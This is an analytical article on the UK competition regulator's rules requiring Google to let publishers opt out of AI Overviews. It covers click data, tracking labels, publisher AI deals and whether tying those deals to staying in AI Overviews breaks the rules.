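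But Google has to provide enough data and internal documents for the CMA to verify what the officer says. It must report how many publishers use each control, how it tested the controls (for example, by trying to make them fail), and how it avoided obtaining withheld content from other sources. It must also give details of any audits it has carried out.

Google told the CMA that the reporting requirements were burdensome and disproportionate and could divert resources from innovation and investment in the UK. It objected to reporting every six months, called an outside audit inefficient, and suggested that its own internal processes should be enough to show compliance.

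The CMA kept the six-monthly reports but agreed to drop the audit. It reasoned that the law already makes Google responsible for demonstrating compliance, and that it would see Google's implementation plan as well as the reports. If it became concerned, it could still appoint an expert or open an investigation. The Movement for an Open Web said the CMA had given more weight to Google's compliance burden than to the harm to publishers. That criticism seems fair about the audit but not about the whole decision, since the CMA imposed several duties that Google had called too onerous.

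A French case is the best argument for an audit. According to the 2025 complaint, the French competition authority found that Google had used press content to train Bard, its chatbot before Gemini, without telling the publishers or the authority. It fined Google €250 million. A publisher could hardly have discovered this on its own. Similarly, a British publisher can see whether its links have disappeared from AI Overviews, but not whether Google is still fine-tuning a model on its new articles. If the CMA waits for a concern before it sends in an expert, it may miss the breaches that are hardest to detect.

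An audit would help only if people trusted the auditor. Impress and its co-signatories objected to a similar role in the draft fair ranking rule because Google would choose and employ the expert.

They also feared that the CMA would treat today's reduced traffic as the baseline, and wanted it to use the higher levels of 2018 or 2023 instead. The CMA plans to monitor impressions, clicks and referrals, but its decision doesn't set a baseline. Using 2018 would also capture losses unrelated to AI, such as readers moving to social media. A trial that applied the new treatment to only some sites or searches would give a better comparison. The complainants had asked the CMA in 2025 to test its remedies in roughly this way.

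### The forecast of closures

The Movement for an Open Web said in June that "in a year the majority of independent publishers could be gone", but gave no figures. Campaigners had been using similar language for some time. In *A new case against Google in UK*, Gomes (2025) quotes Curling calling AI Overviews an "existential threat to independent news".

The joint consultation response is more specific about why small publishers are vulnerable. Some get up to 90% of their traffic from search, and some reported losing 30 to 40% of their traffic overnight, though they blamed those losses on changes to Google's ranking algorithm, not on AI Overviews. The response says that many smaller publishers "may simply cease to exist" if payment comes too late, but it doesn't estimate how many.

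A Reuters Institute survey, cited in the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, found that around a fifth of media leaders expected to lose more than 75% of their search traffic over the next few years because of AI. That number is frightening, but it is a minority's forecast of lost traffic, not closures.

In the earlier example, a newspaper that got 30% of its visits from search had a 4% loss. On the same assumptions, a publisher that got 90% from search would lose 12%. That could close a business that was barely breaking even, but it seems unlikely to close most such publishers within a year. If the same publisher lost 75% of its search traffic, it would lose about two thirds of its visits, and very few sites that depend on advertising could survive that.

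So the danger to some small publishers is real, but little evidence supports the forecast for the majority. The forecast runs until June 2027, and the associations could test it by counting how many of their members close. Outsiders would struggle to do this for the Independent Publishers Alliance, because its website didn't name its members, according to The Star's *Google's AI Overviews hit by EU antitrust complaint from independent publishers* (2025).

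### From too slow to "pause"

On 10 July the Independent Publishers Alliance, the Movement for an Open Web, Impress and the Independent Media Association wrote to the CMA through the law firm Preiskel & Co. Foxglove was not among them. Their main objection, according to the Independent Media Association's *Publishers urge CMA to rethink Google AI Overviews rules*, is that a publisher that opts out can still appear below an AI Overview made from other publishers' work. The evidence on clicks supports this objection.

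They asked the CMA to make Google separate AI Overviews from search and let users turn the summaries off. They also wanted an investigation under the Competition Act, which they said would let publishers seek redress for past harm. They asked the CMA to pause the publisher, fair ranking and user choice rules until the Competition Appeal Tribunal, which reviews CMA decisions, could consider them together.

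The request for a pause is odd because these groups had complained about delay a month earlier. They also wanted Google to separate AI Overviews from search in the meantime. But if the CMA had agreed only to the pause, publishers would have lost a legal right to opt out and had to rely on Google's goodwill.

Their argument that AI Overviews are a separate product is also weak. They quoted Google's statement that its Gemini assistant serves "a distinct end user demand" for generating content rather than finding information. But Google was describing Gemini, not AI Overviews, which people mostly use to find information.

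An off switch for users would bring clicks back wherever people used it, but it's unclear how many would, since few people in Agarwal and Sen's experiment were sure that anything had changed. The CMA hasn't settled its user choice rule. It set out updated proposals in *Google's general search services* (2026), a consultation that opened on 23 September, and published the responses on 26 October.

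### What Google had in place on 3 December

Google had an answer to most of the main duties by the time they took effect, though outsiders can check only some of them.

| Duty | What Google offered by 3 December 2026 | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Control over grounding in search | The Search Console switch, for all sites | Whether excluded pages still influence answers indirectly |
| Control by directory | A separate setting for each registered folder | Whether this is efficient enough for large sites |
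| Control by page | Not due until 3 March 2027 | How it will work |
| Control over training and fine-tuning | Google-Extended | Whether Google keeps withheld work out of its models |
| Engagement figures | Impressions, clicks and click-through rates | Whether they are detailed enough |
| No penalty for opting out | A promise not to use the switch as a ranking signal | Whether rankings suffer anyway |

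By then, Google also had to explain how it credits sources and checks its AI answers for accuracy, and it must give the CMA copies of those explanations with the January report.

By 5 December the CMA did not appear to have announced any finding on Google's compliance, and the three groups did not appear to have made a new complaint about it. Hayter had said in June that he didn't expect the CMA to fine Google, because Google was already testing the controls, but that fines were "always there as a backstop".

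The Movement for an Open Web thought the rules would help publishers only if publishers handled enforcement themselves. Hayter described publishers as "very engaged businesses" that could look after their own interests. That description fits a national newspaper better than the businesses behind the 2025 complaint, most of which had 8 to 20 employees. A newsroom that small can use the switch, but it may have nobody to track its rankings before and after using it. It can at least complain to Google, which must tell the CMA in its next report which concerns outsiders raised and what it did about them.

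## Search specialists: missing click data and doubts about take-up

Publishers that can't track their own rankings often hire specialists in search engine optimisation (SEO), which means making pages easier to find through search. Much of what these specialists wrote in June was about the data Google released alongside the switch, which didn't include clicks. Their clients would soon ask them whether to opt out.

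Barry Schwartz, who edits Search Engine Roundtable, called the new tools a "good and welcome step forward". He also noted that click data was missing, and joked that none of his readers would have expected any. When he asked Google about it, a spokesperson said the company would add more metrics over time.

Other specialists were less patient about the missing click data. Glenn Gabe of G-Squared Interactive wrote "No click data. NOT Awesome", and Joy Hawkins of Sterling Sky said she could "only imagine why they wouldn't include clicks". Search Engine Journal's *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out, But Not The Data* quotes both, along with the consultant Aleyda Solís, who said "it's a start". Barry Adams noted in SISTRIX's *Google Must Report AI Search Data in UK* that every other performance report in Search Console includes clicks, and called their absence "quite telling".

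Adams and Hawkins were hinting that the numbers would embarrass Google. That is possible, but nobody outside the company could check it in June.

### What the June reports counted

Google launched separate reports on 3 June for the AI features in Search and Discover. According to Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026), they count a site's impressions in those features. Owners can break down the total by page, country and date, and also by device in the Search report. At first, only a small group of UK site owners had access.

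Schwartz found that the data seemed to start on 18 May 2026. AI Overviews had been in the UK for more than a year and a half by then, so publishers can't use the reports to see what changed when AI Overviews arrived. The data also starts only a day before Google announced its May changes to Search, so there is almost no baseline for measuring their effects.

Publishers can't judge from impressions alone whether appearing in AI answers is worthwhile. Suppose a newspaper's court report and its guide to descaling a kettle each appear in 10,000 AI answers. If 300 people click through to the court report and 20 to the guide, the paper might keep its news in AI answers and withdraw its household advice. But the June reports would have shown the same 10,000 impressions for both pages.

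Publishers also could not use impressions to test Google's claims about click quality. Search Engine Journal noted that Liz Reid, Google's vice president of Search, had described AI Overviews as removing "bounce clicks", roughly visits from people who would have left at once. To check this for its own readers, a publisher needs to know who clicked and what they did next.

Natalie Arney, a freelance SEO consultant, wrote that the switch gave publishers "the exit door" and the reports showed "what it would cost to walk through it". She overstated what the reports showed, which was little more than an upper limit on the clicks at stake.

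### Google's case against separate figures

The CMA also expected Google to provide clicks, click-through rates and a way to recognise visits from AI answers by 3 December. It let Google combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode, although 16 consultation respondents, including the BBC, Skyscanner and Trainline, had asked for separate ones.

Google gave the CMA two reasons for combining the figures. It argued that the two features increasingly work as one, and that separate figures would be volatile and hard to compare over time. The CMA redacted Google's explanation of what would cause the volatility, so outsiders can't judge how serious it would be.

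Combined figures can be misleading too. Suppose people click a site's links 2% of the time in AI Overviews and 0.5% of the time in AI Mode (invented rates):

| | Impressions in AI Overviews | Impressions in AI Mode | Total clicks | Combined click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 8,000 | 2,000 | 170 | 1.7% |
| Second month | 2,000 | 8,000 | 80 | 0.8% |

The combined rate falls by more than half, although people are just as likely to click in each feature as before. The site's owner might conclude that the site's pages had got worse, when Google had moved people from one feature to the other. This worry seems realistic because Google has been steering people towards AI Mode.

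The CMA still had a reasonable case for accepting combined figures. Google's switch covers every AI feature at once, so a publisher deciding whether to use it mainly needs the total. Separate figures would be more useful for deciding what to charge for AI Mode or what to write.

The CMA was firmer about the quality of clicks, disagreeing with Google that most publishers could already judge this from Search Console and their own analytics. It decided that labelled visits would let each site judge for itself. A newspaper can count subscriptions and a shop can count sales, without having to trust a quality score designed by Google. Some respondents also wanted Google to indicate whether a visitor was a person or a machine, but the CMA did not require this.

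### Clicks arrive two days before the deadline

For most of the autumn, it was unclear whether Google would be ready for the UK deadline. In early October, Schwartz (2026) reported in *Google Testing Appending URL Tracking Parameters To Links In AI Overviews* that Google appeared to be testing tracking labels on links. A month later, Southern (2026) reported in *Google Says No AI Click Reporting News Yet, Ahead Of UK Deadline* that Google still had nothing to announce about adding more AI data to Search Console.

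One site opted out and used the result to estimate that Google's AI features had been sending it 21% of its clicks, as Southern (2026) reported in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*. Because click data was missing, the owner had to give up this traffic to measure it. The site's ordinary listings may also have gained some clicks, in which case it lost less than 21% overall. One site's result can't show what others would lose.

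On 1 December Google began adding clicks and click-through rates to the reports for sites worldwide. It also began adding "googsrc=ai-uk" to the end of a page's address when someone in the UK clicks a link in an AI Overview, in AI Mode or in an AI feature in Discover, which lets the site's analytics software identify those visits.

| What the CMA expects | In June 2026 | By 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
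| Impressions in AI features | Yes, for some UK sites | Yes |
| Clicks from AI features | No | Yes, from 1 December |
| Click-through rate | No | Yes, from 1 December |
| A way to recognise visits from AI features | No | Yes, for visits from the UK |

Click data had arrived by the deadline, and Google appears to have met the duty on metrics. But Google described the change on 1 December as the start of a rollout, so some site owners may have had to wait longer. The timing suggests the deadline mattered, though the CMA's rule didn't require Google to give the figures to sites with no UK audience.

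*Google Added googsrc=ai-uk To UK Google Search AI Features* (Schwartz, 2026) describes several early problems with the label. Marie Haynes checked several sites and found that Google Analytics was counting the labelled visits as ordinary search traffic, so site owners won't notice them unless they set up a filter. Gerry White, another SEO specialist, said the label was interfering with stored copies of pages at Cloudflare. Services like Cloudflare keep a copy of each page to deliver it quickly, and they may treat an address with a new ending as a new page.

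Shared links cause a different error. If someone opens an article from an AI Overview and pastes its address into a group chat, the label goes with it, and everyone who taps the link looks like a visitor from Google's AI. Southern (2026), in *Google's UK AI Click Tag Is Already Showing Up In Shared Links*, advises site owners to also check the referrer, the browser's record of where a visitor came from.

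### What the first figures suggest

Google said on 1 December that its AI features were sending billions of clicks to the web every week. It also said that half of the sites with daily impressions in those features have a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. "I chuckle when I read these Google statements for some reason," Schwartz (2026) wrote in *New Google Search Console Generative AI Click, Query & Impression Share Data*.

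He didn't explain why, but there are good reasons for doubt. If half the sites do better in the AI features, the other half do the same or worse. The statistic also counts a hobby blog and a national newspaper equally, so it doesn't show where most of the clicks go. And visits can fall even when the click-through rate is high, because the figures leave out people who read an AI answer and never needed to click.

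Steven Wilson-Beales, who writes a newsletter for publishers, checked Google's claim against the sites he could see. In *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found* (2026), he reports that most had a lower click-through rate in the AI features than in Search overall. Between the two periods he compared, AI impressions in Search rose on every site, but click-through rates fell on most. He says his sites aren't a fair sample of the web, and he doesn't give their figures, so his findings are little more than a reason for publishers to check their own data.

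On most of the publishers' sites he checked, the AI features in Discover accounted for a large share of impressions but a much smaller share of clicks. People may be getting all they need from the summaries, or Google may be choosing stories that would have attracted few clicks anyway. The reports don't show which.

He also found on two sites that recent articles had a higher click-through rate in AI features than older ones. Ordinary search showed the same pattern on both sites, so any advantage for newspapers may have little to do with AI.

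News publishers face a further problem because Google sometimes puts its Top Stories row inside an AI Overview, and Google doesn't say in its help pages whether clicks on those headlines count as AI clicks. If they do, a newspaper could mistake clicks on Top Stories headlines, which readers already used before AI Overviews, for clicks on the links to its reporting in the AI's text.

Wilson-Beales suggests that publishers add up their AI clicks before deciding whether to opt out. He calls this the traffic "exposed" by leaving and distinguishes it from the traffic a site would lose. If a newspaper gets 1,000 clicks a week from AI features, and 300 of those readers would otherwise have clicked its ordinary link, it would lose only 700 clicks by leaving.

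Google also announced query groups, which will show site owners the topics people were asking about when their site appeared. It said it couldn't show individual questions for privacy reasons, because so many are unique. The News Media Association and the News/Media Alliance had asked for this kind of information, but the CMA hadn't required it.

### Forrest's argument

Stuart Forrest was until recently global audience development director at Bauer, a magazine publisher. In a June post quoted by Ponsford, he said the new controls were not a breakthrough. He said impressions were "not enough information to make a real decision" about the value of AI Overviews. He also objected that publishers had to opt out instead of being asked to opt in. He thought the two problems made each other worse and predicted that "almost no-one" would use the control because of the "commercial inertia of staying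 in when most competitors won't opt out".

He was right about the data in June, but the December figures remove part of the objection, since a publisher can now see how many clicks it would be putting at risk. No report of clicks could show how many visits the summaries have taken away, or how many a publisher would regain by leaving. Publishers would have to run experiments to find out.

The second half of his argument doesn't depend on the data. A site that opts out on its own gains little, because Google can usually produce the summary without it, so most owners have no strong reason to change a setting that defaults to "include". Better data could even make some owners less likely to opt out. An owner who sees 1,000 clicks a week in a report may be more reluctant to give them up than one who sees only impressions. But an owner who finds that the AI features send almost no visitors has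 little to lose by opting out, and might do so on principle or to try to negotiate a payment.

"Almost no-one" may therefore be too strong for publishers with exclusive material to sell, but it seems about right for ordinary sites with plenty of substitutes.

### Why shops and newspapers might choose differently

Nick LeRoy, an independent SEO consultant, also expected competitors to matter, but he favoured staying in and called disappearing from the AI features "a pretty dumb move". Search Engine Land's *Google just released an AI opt-out feature* reports his argument that people will keep using AI Overviews no matter which sites opt out. If the travel site Expedia left, he wrote, people would still plan holidays and Google would show them another company.

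LeRoy also had little sympathy for complaints about the data. SEO specialists have always worked with estimated search volumes and incomplete records of what led to a sale, and he said some of his biggest successes came from acting on rough signals. He wants companies to track how often AI answers mention them as well as how many people click. A customer might first see a brand in an AI Overview, look it up later and then buy through an advertisement, and a report that credits only the last click would leave out the AI Overview.

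This is good advice for a company that sells kettles. It publishes product descriptions to sell those kettles, so it is happy for Google to repeat them. Someone who reads in an AI Overview that its kettle is quiet still has to buy one, so the company may profit even if nobody clicks through to its site.

A newspaper sells the text itself. If an AI Overview gives the result of a court case, many readers won't need to open the article, and the paper earns no advertising revenue from those who don't. A mention might still introduce the paper to someone who later subscribes, but that return is much less certain than a shop's sale of a kettle. Harry Clarkson-Bennett, who told SISTRIX that he had supported the CMA's work, wanted publishers to have click data and "appropriate leverage" as well as an opt-out. LeRoy's article doesn't discuss bargaining with Google, perhaps because few shops would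 expect Google to pay them for a mention.

Many sites fall between the two. A recipe site funded by advertising is in much the same position as the newspaper, while one that exists mainly to sell cookbooks is closer to the shop. Shops and travel companies also want good data, even if they don't intend to leave. Trainline, which sells rail tickets, asked the CMA for figures on how often visits lead to a purchase.

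### What the poll can show

The only figure on take-up in most of the coverage came from Schwartz. In his June article, he recalled that 33% of the SEO specialists he had asked said they would block Google's AI features, but he doubted many would do it.

He had run the poll on X on 28 January, the day the CMA published its draft rule. He asked: "Would you block Google from using your content for AI Overviews and AI Mode". Search Engine Roundtable's *Poll* (2026) gives the results from just over 350 responses:

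- 33.2% would block Google.
- 41.9% would not.
- 24.9% weren't sure.

The headline of Schwartz's Search Engine Land article, *1/3rd of publishers say they will block Google Search AI-generative features*, refers to publishers, but according to the text he asked the SEO community on X. He also wrote that "most" would not opt out, although the share was 41.9%.

Anyone who saw Schwartz's poll could answer it, and the people who saw it were mostly those who follow search news on X. Some may run no site of their own, while others may advise dozens of sites. The margin of error for a random sample of 350 publishers, about five percentage points either way, therefore doesn't apply to the 33%, and polling more people in the same way wouldn't fix this.

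The respondents also didn't know how the opt-out would work, because Google had said only that it was exploring one, and they had no click data. Schwartz thought most people didn't know yet what they would do. The poll is decent evidence that this group was divided before the switch existed, but it is a poor guide to how many sites would use it.

Schwartz also cited a Press Gazette finding that 79% of almost 100 leading news sites in the UK and the US blocked at least one crawler used for AI training. Those publishers were willing to refuse AI companies, but blocking such a crawler doesn't remove a site's links from Google's AI answers, whereas using Google's switch does. His doubt about the 33% therefore seems well founded, because it is easier to say yes in a poll than to give up visits. He had no count of opt-outs to support it, though, and Google doesn't appear to have published one since.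 In January he advised site owners to test the opt-out once it existed, and since 1 December they have had much better data for such tests.

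## Google's AI deals and the decision to opt out or stay

By the time publishers could opt out, Google was already paying some of them to take part in its AI experiments. In June 2026 the press reported that a publisher would have to stay in AI Overviews to get one of these deals. If that is right, some publishers that opt out could miss out on payments from Google as well as lose clicks.

### What the deals cover

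Google announced the pilot programme in December 2025. *Google announces AI deals with publishers* (Ponsford, 2025) lists the Guardian, the Washington Post, Der Spiegel, El País and the Times of India among the first participants. Google's *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* describes two of the experiments: AI-written overviews of articles on the participants' Google News pages, and audio briefings. Google said both would credit the publisher and link to its articles. It separately arranged for the Associated Press, South Korea's Yonhap and others to supply current information to the Gemini app.

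Google said its partnerships with publishers paid for "extended display rights and content delivery methods like APIs", which roughly means showing more of an article and receiving it through a direct feed. It didn't call the deals licences. Ponsford noted that most of Google's existing partnerships came under Google News Showcase, which had paid publishers at least $1 billion since 2020. Many in the industry saw Showcase as a way for Google to buy goodwill, so the payments are a poor guide to what the journalism is worth to Google.

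The Financial Times made its own deal with Google in February 2026. Google had avoided the word "licensing", but the FT's chief executive, Jon Slade, used it, saying the deal involved "licensing FT journalism into a series of AI pilot projects" (Tobitt (2026), in *Google promises ‘more focused deals’ with news publishers*). He added that he didn't yet know exactly where it would lead. The FT had had the deal for almost four months when Slade welcomed the CMA's order in June.

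By the summer Google was reportedly asking publishers for more. On 25 June The Information, a technology news site, reported that Google was offering to promote publishers in the article overviews in Google News and in Gemini. According to PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training*, which summarises the report, Google wanted broad rights over their content in return, possibly including the right to train AI models on it. Publishers that declined would eventually lose the annual fee Google paid them for featuring their articles in Google News, because Google planned to end that older programme.

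The Information attributed these terms to one unnamed source. In the statement PYMNTS quotes, Google neither confirmed nor denied them, saying only that it was expanding its partnerships through the pilot "to explore how AI can drive more engaged audiences". If the account is right, a publisher that signed might have little use for Google-Extended, since it would already have sold Google the right to train on its work.

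### The reported condition

The New York Post, however, reported on 26 June that Google would exclude publishers from the pilot deals if they opted out of AI Overviews. Tobitt (2026), in *‘Travesty’ if publishers don’t take up chance to opt out*, repeated this as something Google had "reportedly threatened", without naming a source or including a reply from Google. The article's less careful subheading said the new deals meant that publishers couldn't opt out.

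The contracts don't appear to be public, so outsiders can't check either claim. If both are true, together they would increase the financial loss from opting out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a newspaper gets £100,000 a year under the older Google News programme and would get the same under the pilot. If it opts out of AI Overviews, it can't join the pilot, so it would lose £100,000 a year when the older programme ends. It would also lose its clicks from AI answers.

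Most publishers have no such deal to lose, but the condition could still affect them. Google seems most likely to offer deals to well-known titles with a lot of original reporting, whose departure would also harm AI answers the most. If Google pays them to stay, it has less reason to worry about other publishers leaving.

### What the panel advised

On 30 June four speakers discussed the opt-out at Press Gazette's AI Summit in London. The panel's sponsor was Prorata, an AI company that promises to share revenue with publishers according to how much of each answer comes from their work. Two of the speakers had links to the company. Eugene Huang co-founded Prorata and is its senior strategy adviser, and Owen Meredith is managing director of public policy at the Daily Mail, an early investor in Prorata. Meredith led the News Media Association until May.

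Huang said it would be a "travesty" if none of the publishers in the room opted out. He wanted them to experiment early because the CMA would be watching how the industry reacted, and because in 18 or 36 months their traffic might have fallen so far that they would be afraid to change the setting.

Prorata stands to gain if publishers start charging for AI answers, but Huang's first point is correct. The CMA plans to track how many publishers use the controls, and which kinds of publisher, so that it can identify barriers. Low take-up could hurt publishers that want the CMA to go further, because Google could present it as a sign that publishers are happy with AI Overviews, when they may be staying because they can't afford to leave. It would help if publishers that stay in reluctantly told the CMA why.

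His second point holds only if a growing share of a site's visits comes from links in AI answers. Otherwise, a publisher loses little by waiting.

Meredith thought publishers "should be looking to exercise" their right to opt out, but said they first needed to look at how it interacts with the CMA's fair ranking rule. He also told the panel that Prorata's approach, payment based on attribution, wouldn't suit every case, because a spoken credit gives a publisher something very different from a link.

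Josh Muncke, who leads generative AI at The Economist, described the opt-out as another thing to test. He expected publishers to split between those that lock down their content and try to bring readers directly to their own site or app, and those that open it up so that AI systems can find and use it. The choice is less stark than that because Google's controls already let a publisher keep one folder out of AI answers and leave another in. But Muncke was also talking about staff and money, which are harder to divide between the two approaches.

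Lord Vaizey, a former Conservative culture minister, compared the dispute to the music industry's fight with the file-sharing service Napster. He said AI companies should credit and pay for what they use. In Tobitt's account, he offered no advice on the switch.

People at the event also worried that publishers would weaken any collective effort by taking quick money. Huang thought publishers should both negotiate their own deals and join industry groups. He mentioned reports that OpenAI wanted to sign the top two publishers in each market and leave out the rest. Muncke announced that The Economist was joining SPUR, a coalition of more than 30 news publishers that is developing a standard for how AI companies report their use of content. The standard could help publishers work out what to charge, but it wouldn't stop some from settling for less.

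### Whether the condition would break the CMA's rule

No condition Google set in June could have broken the publisher conduct requirement at the time, because the ban on retaliation only came into force on 3 December. The CMA doesn't appear to have ruled on whether Google can keep such a condition now, and lawyers don't appear to have published an opinion on it. The wording supports two readings.

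Under paragraph 9, Google must not "seek to prevent publishers from, or penalise them for," using the controls. The examples it gives are pushing publishers' content down in ordinary search or otherwise disadvantaging them there. On a narrow reading, the ban covers only penalties of this kind, not the loss of a payment. The CMA's interpretative notes support this reading, because the conduct they tell Google to avoid concerns only ranking and presentation. They also say that Google doesn't breach the paragraph by negotiating an agreement with a publisher about "that publisher's use of the controls".

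On a wide reading, the examples do not limit what counts as a penalty. The CMA's plain-language guide from August also introduces demotion with the words "for example". A publisher could argue that losing a valuable contract is as much a penalty as losing a place in the results. Money for staying in is plainly an incentive, and the publisher could add that the CMA based paragraph 9 on its power to stop Google "requiring or incentivising" publishers to use its AI services alongside search.

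According to the Act's explanatory notes, which the CMA quoted in January, the power also covers a firm that ties together two parts of the same designated activity. It therefore wouldn't help Google to argue that AI Overviews are part of search.

The argument about incentives goes too far, though. The phrase describes what the CMA has the power to prevent, whereas paragraph 9 itself bans preventing and penalising. If paragraph 9 banned every incentive, Google couldn't pay anyone to stay in AI Overviews, but the CMA hopes the order will lead to such payments. Google, as the buyer, also has to be able to refuse to pay for content a publisher withholds.

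So the answer probably depends on what the money is for:

| What Google does | Likely result under paragraph 9 |
|---|---|
| Pays for content in AI Overviews, and stops paying if the publisher leaves | Allowed |
| Refuses a deal on other AI features to a publisher that has left AI Overviews | Unclear, but the notes favour Google |
| Cancels an existing payment for something unrelated because the publisher left | Quite possibly a penalty |
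| Pushes the publisher down the ordinary results because it left | Forbidden |

The reported condition seems to belong in the second row. The features Google announced for the pilot were in Google News and Gemini, so a publisher could supply content for them and still stay out of AI Overviews. Google would be using payment for that content to discourage the publisher from opting out of AI Overviews. This resembles the tying that led to the order, except that a publisher that opted out would lose money instead of search traffic. But the notes permit agreements about the use of the controls without specifying what the payment must be for, so Google has the stronger argument.

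Google's plan to end the older Google News fee comes closer to fitting the third row, but doesn't fully fit. According to PYMNTS, Google would stop paying the fee to publishers that didn't join the pilot, whatever their reason. For the change to fit, a publisher would have to show that Google had designed it to keep that publisher from opting out.

The CMA can update the notes, and it might want to if Google turns out to be offering deals only to publishers that don't opt out. The CMA intends to treat new deals as a sign that Google has more reason to pay for content. But under that condition, the number of deals could rise because publishers had given up the opt-out, not because the opt-out had strengthened their position.

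### What the fair ranking rule adds

The fair ranking requirement takes effect on 17 December. When ranking unpaid results, Google must not consider whether a publisher advertises with it, has any other commercial arrangement with it, or has opted out of its AI features. Some respondents had asked for an explicit reference to AI licensing deals, but the CMA replied in its *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) that the existing wording already covered them.

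Google therefore can't offer a pilot partner a higher place in the results or demote a publisher that turns down a deal. The fair ranking rule also gives sites that opt out stronger protection than the publisher rule does. It bars Google from using the opt-out as a ranking factor for any purpose, while the publisher rule's notes are about changes *meant* to disadvantage those sites.

But the rule applies to ranking and presentation, not to payments, so it doesn't stop Google from reserving its deals for publishers that stay in. It also covers only products within Google's general search designation. That excludes Gemini, where pilot partners were reportedly offered promotion.

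Meredith told the panel that the rule went further, and that a publisher's content should rank above an AI Overview when it is the most relevant to a search. If he were right, the rule could do more for traffic than the opt-out, because Agarwal and Sen found that nearly all the lost clicks came from searches with the AI Overview at the top.

The text gives him some support. It covers how Google ranks ordinary results relative to its AI features and requires Google to apply the same objective criteria to its own products as to equivalent ones from other companies. The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* list relevance and quality among those criteria, but don't say that the most relevant article must come first. Google could argue that a summary of several articles is more useful than any one of them, or that a summary and a news report aren't equivalent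 products. A publisher might ask the CMA to enforce Meredith's version, and Google would certainly dispute it.

The rule also creates a route for complaints. If at least 50 publishers report harm within 30 business days of a major ranking change taking effect, Google must send the details to the CMA. Titles owned by the same company count separately, which helps large groups. But the process doesn't cover a complaint that is only about one publisher falling below another in the rankings, so it would be of little use to a site that opted out alone and then dropped.

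### Who had opted out by December

No major publisher appears to have announced by 5 December that it had opted out. At least one site did so, the one whose owner estimated that Google's AI features had supplied 21% of its clicks. Known opt-outs are far below the third of SEO specialists who said in January that they would block Google, though sites can opt out without announcing it.

In June, Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use* called the opt-out a "theoretical right", partly because Google was slow to release the data publishers needed. The best account of what publishers did next is Abu-Fadel (2026), *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out*, an AI-drafted and human-edited summary of another Digiday report. In it, Chris Dicker, chief executive of Candr Media, which owns the product review site Trusted Reviews,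 said that "everyone is holding off", though this is one executive's impression of the industry rather than a count. He didn't think publishers would switch off a large part of their activity without knowing how much traffic it brought in.

Muncke had talked on the panel about testing the controls, but four months later he said The Economist hadn't yet done so. He wanted to make "more structured, data-driven calls". Carly Steven, now the Daily Mail's director of ecommerce and commercial editorial, said in October that "it does still matter that we're on the surfaces where users are".

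Steven sounded more inclined to stay than Meredith had in June, although they work for the same publisher. Their views are compatible if the Mail wants the right to withdraw mainly as leverage, or plans to use it on only some of its pages. Neither committed the paper to a decision.

David Buttle, who founded SPUR, thought Google wanted to send publishers just enough traffic that they would stay in its AI search features voluntarily and not press for a different exchange of value. Google had recently made links in its AI answers more prominent and added carousels of current articles. Better links would benefit publishers, who would have reason to object only if the added visits didn't make up for those the summaries take away.

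Dicker had expected the click data to arrive shortly before Black Friday, when an experiment is riskiest for a product review site. It arrived on 1 December, four days after Black Friday but in the middle of the Christmas shopping season. Publishers that had waited for the data had had less than a week to study it, and a review site might sensibly wait until January to test the switch.
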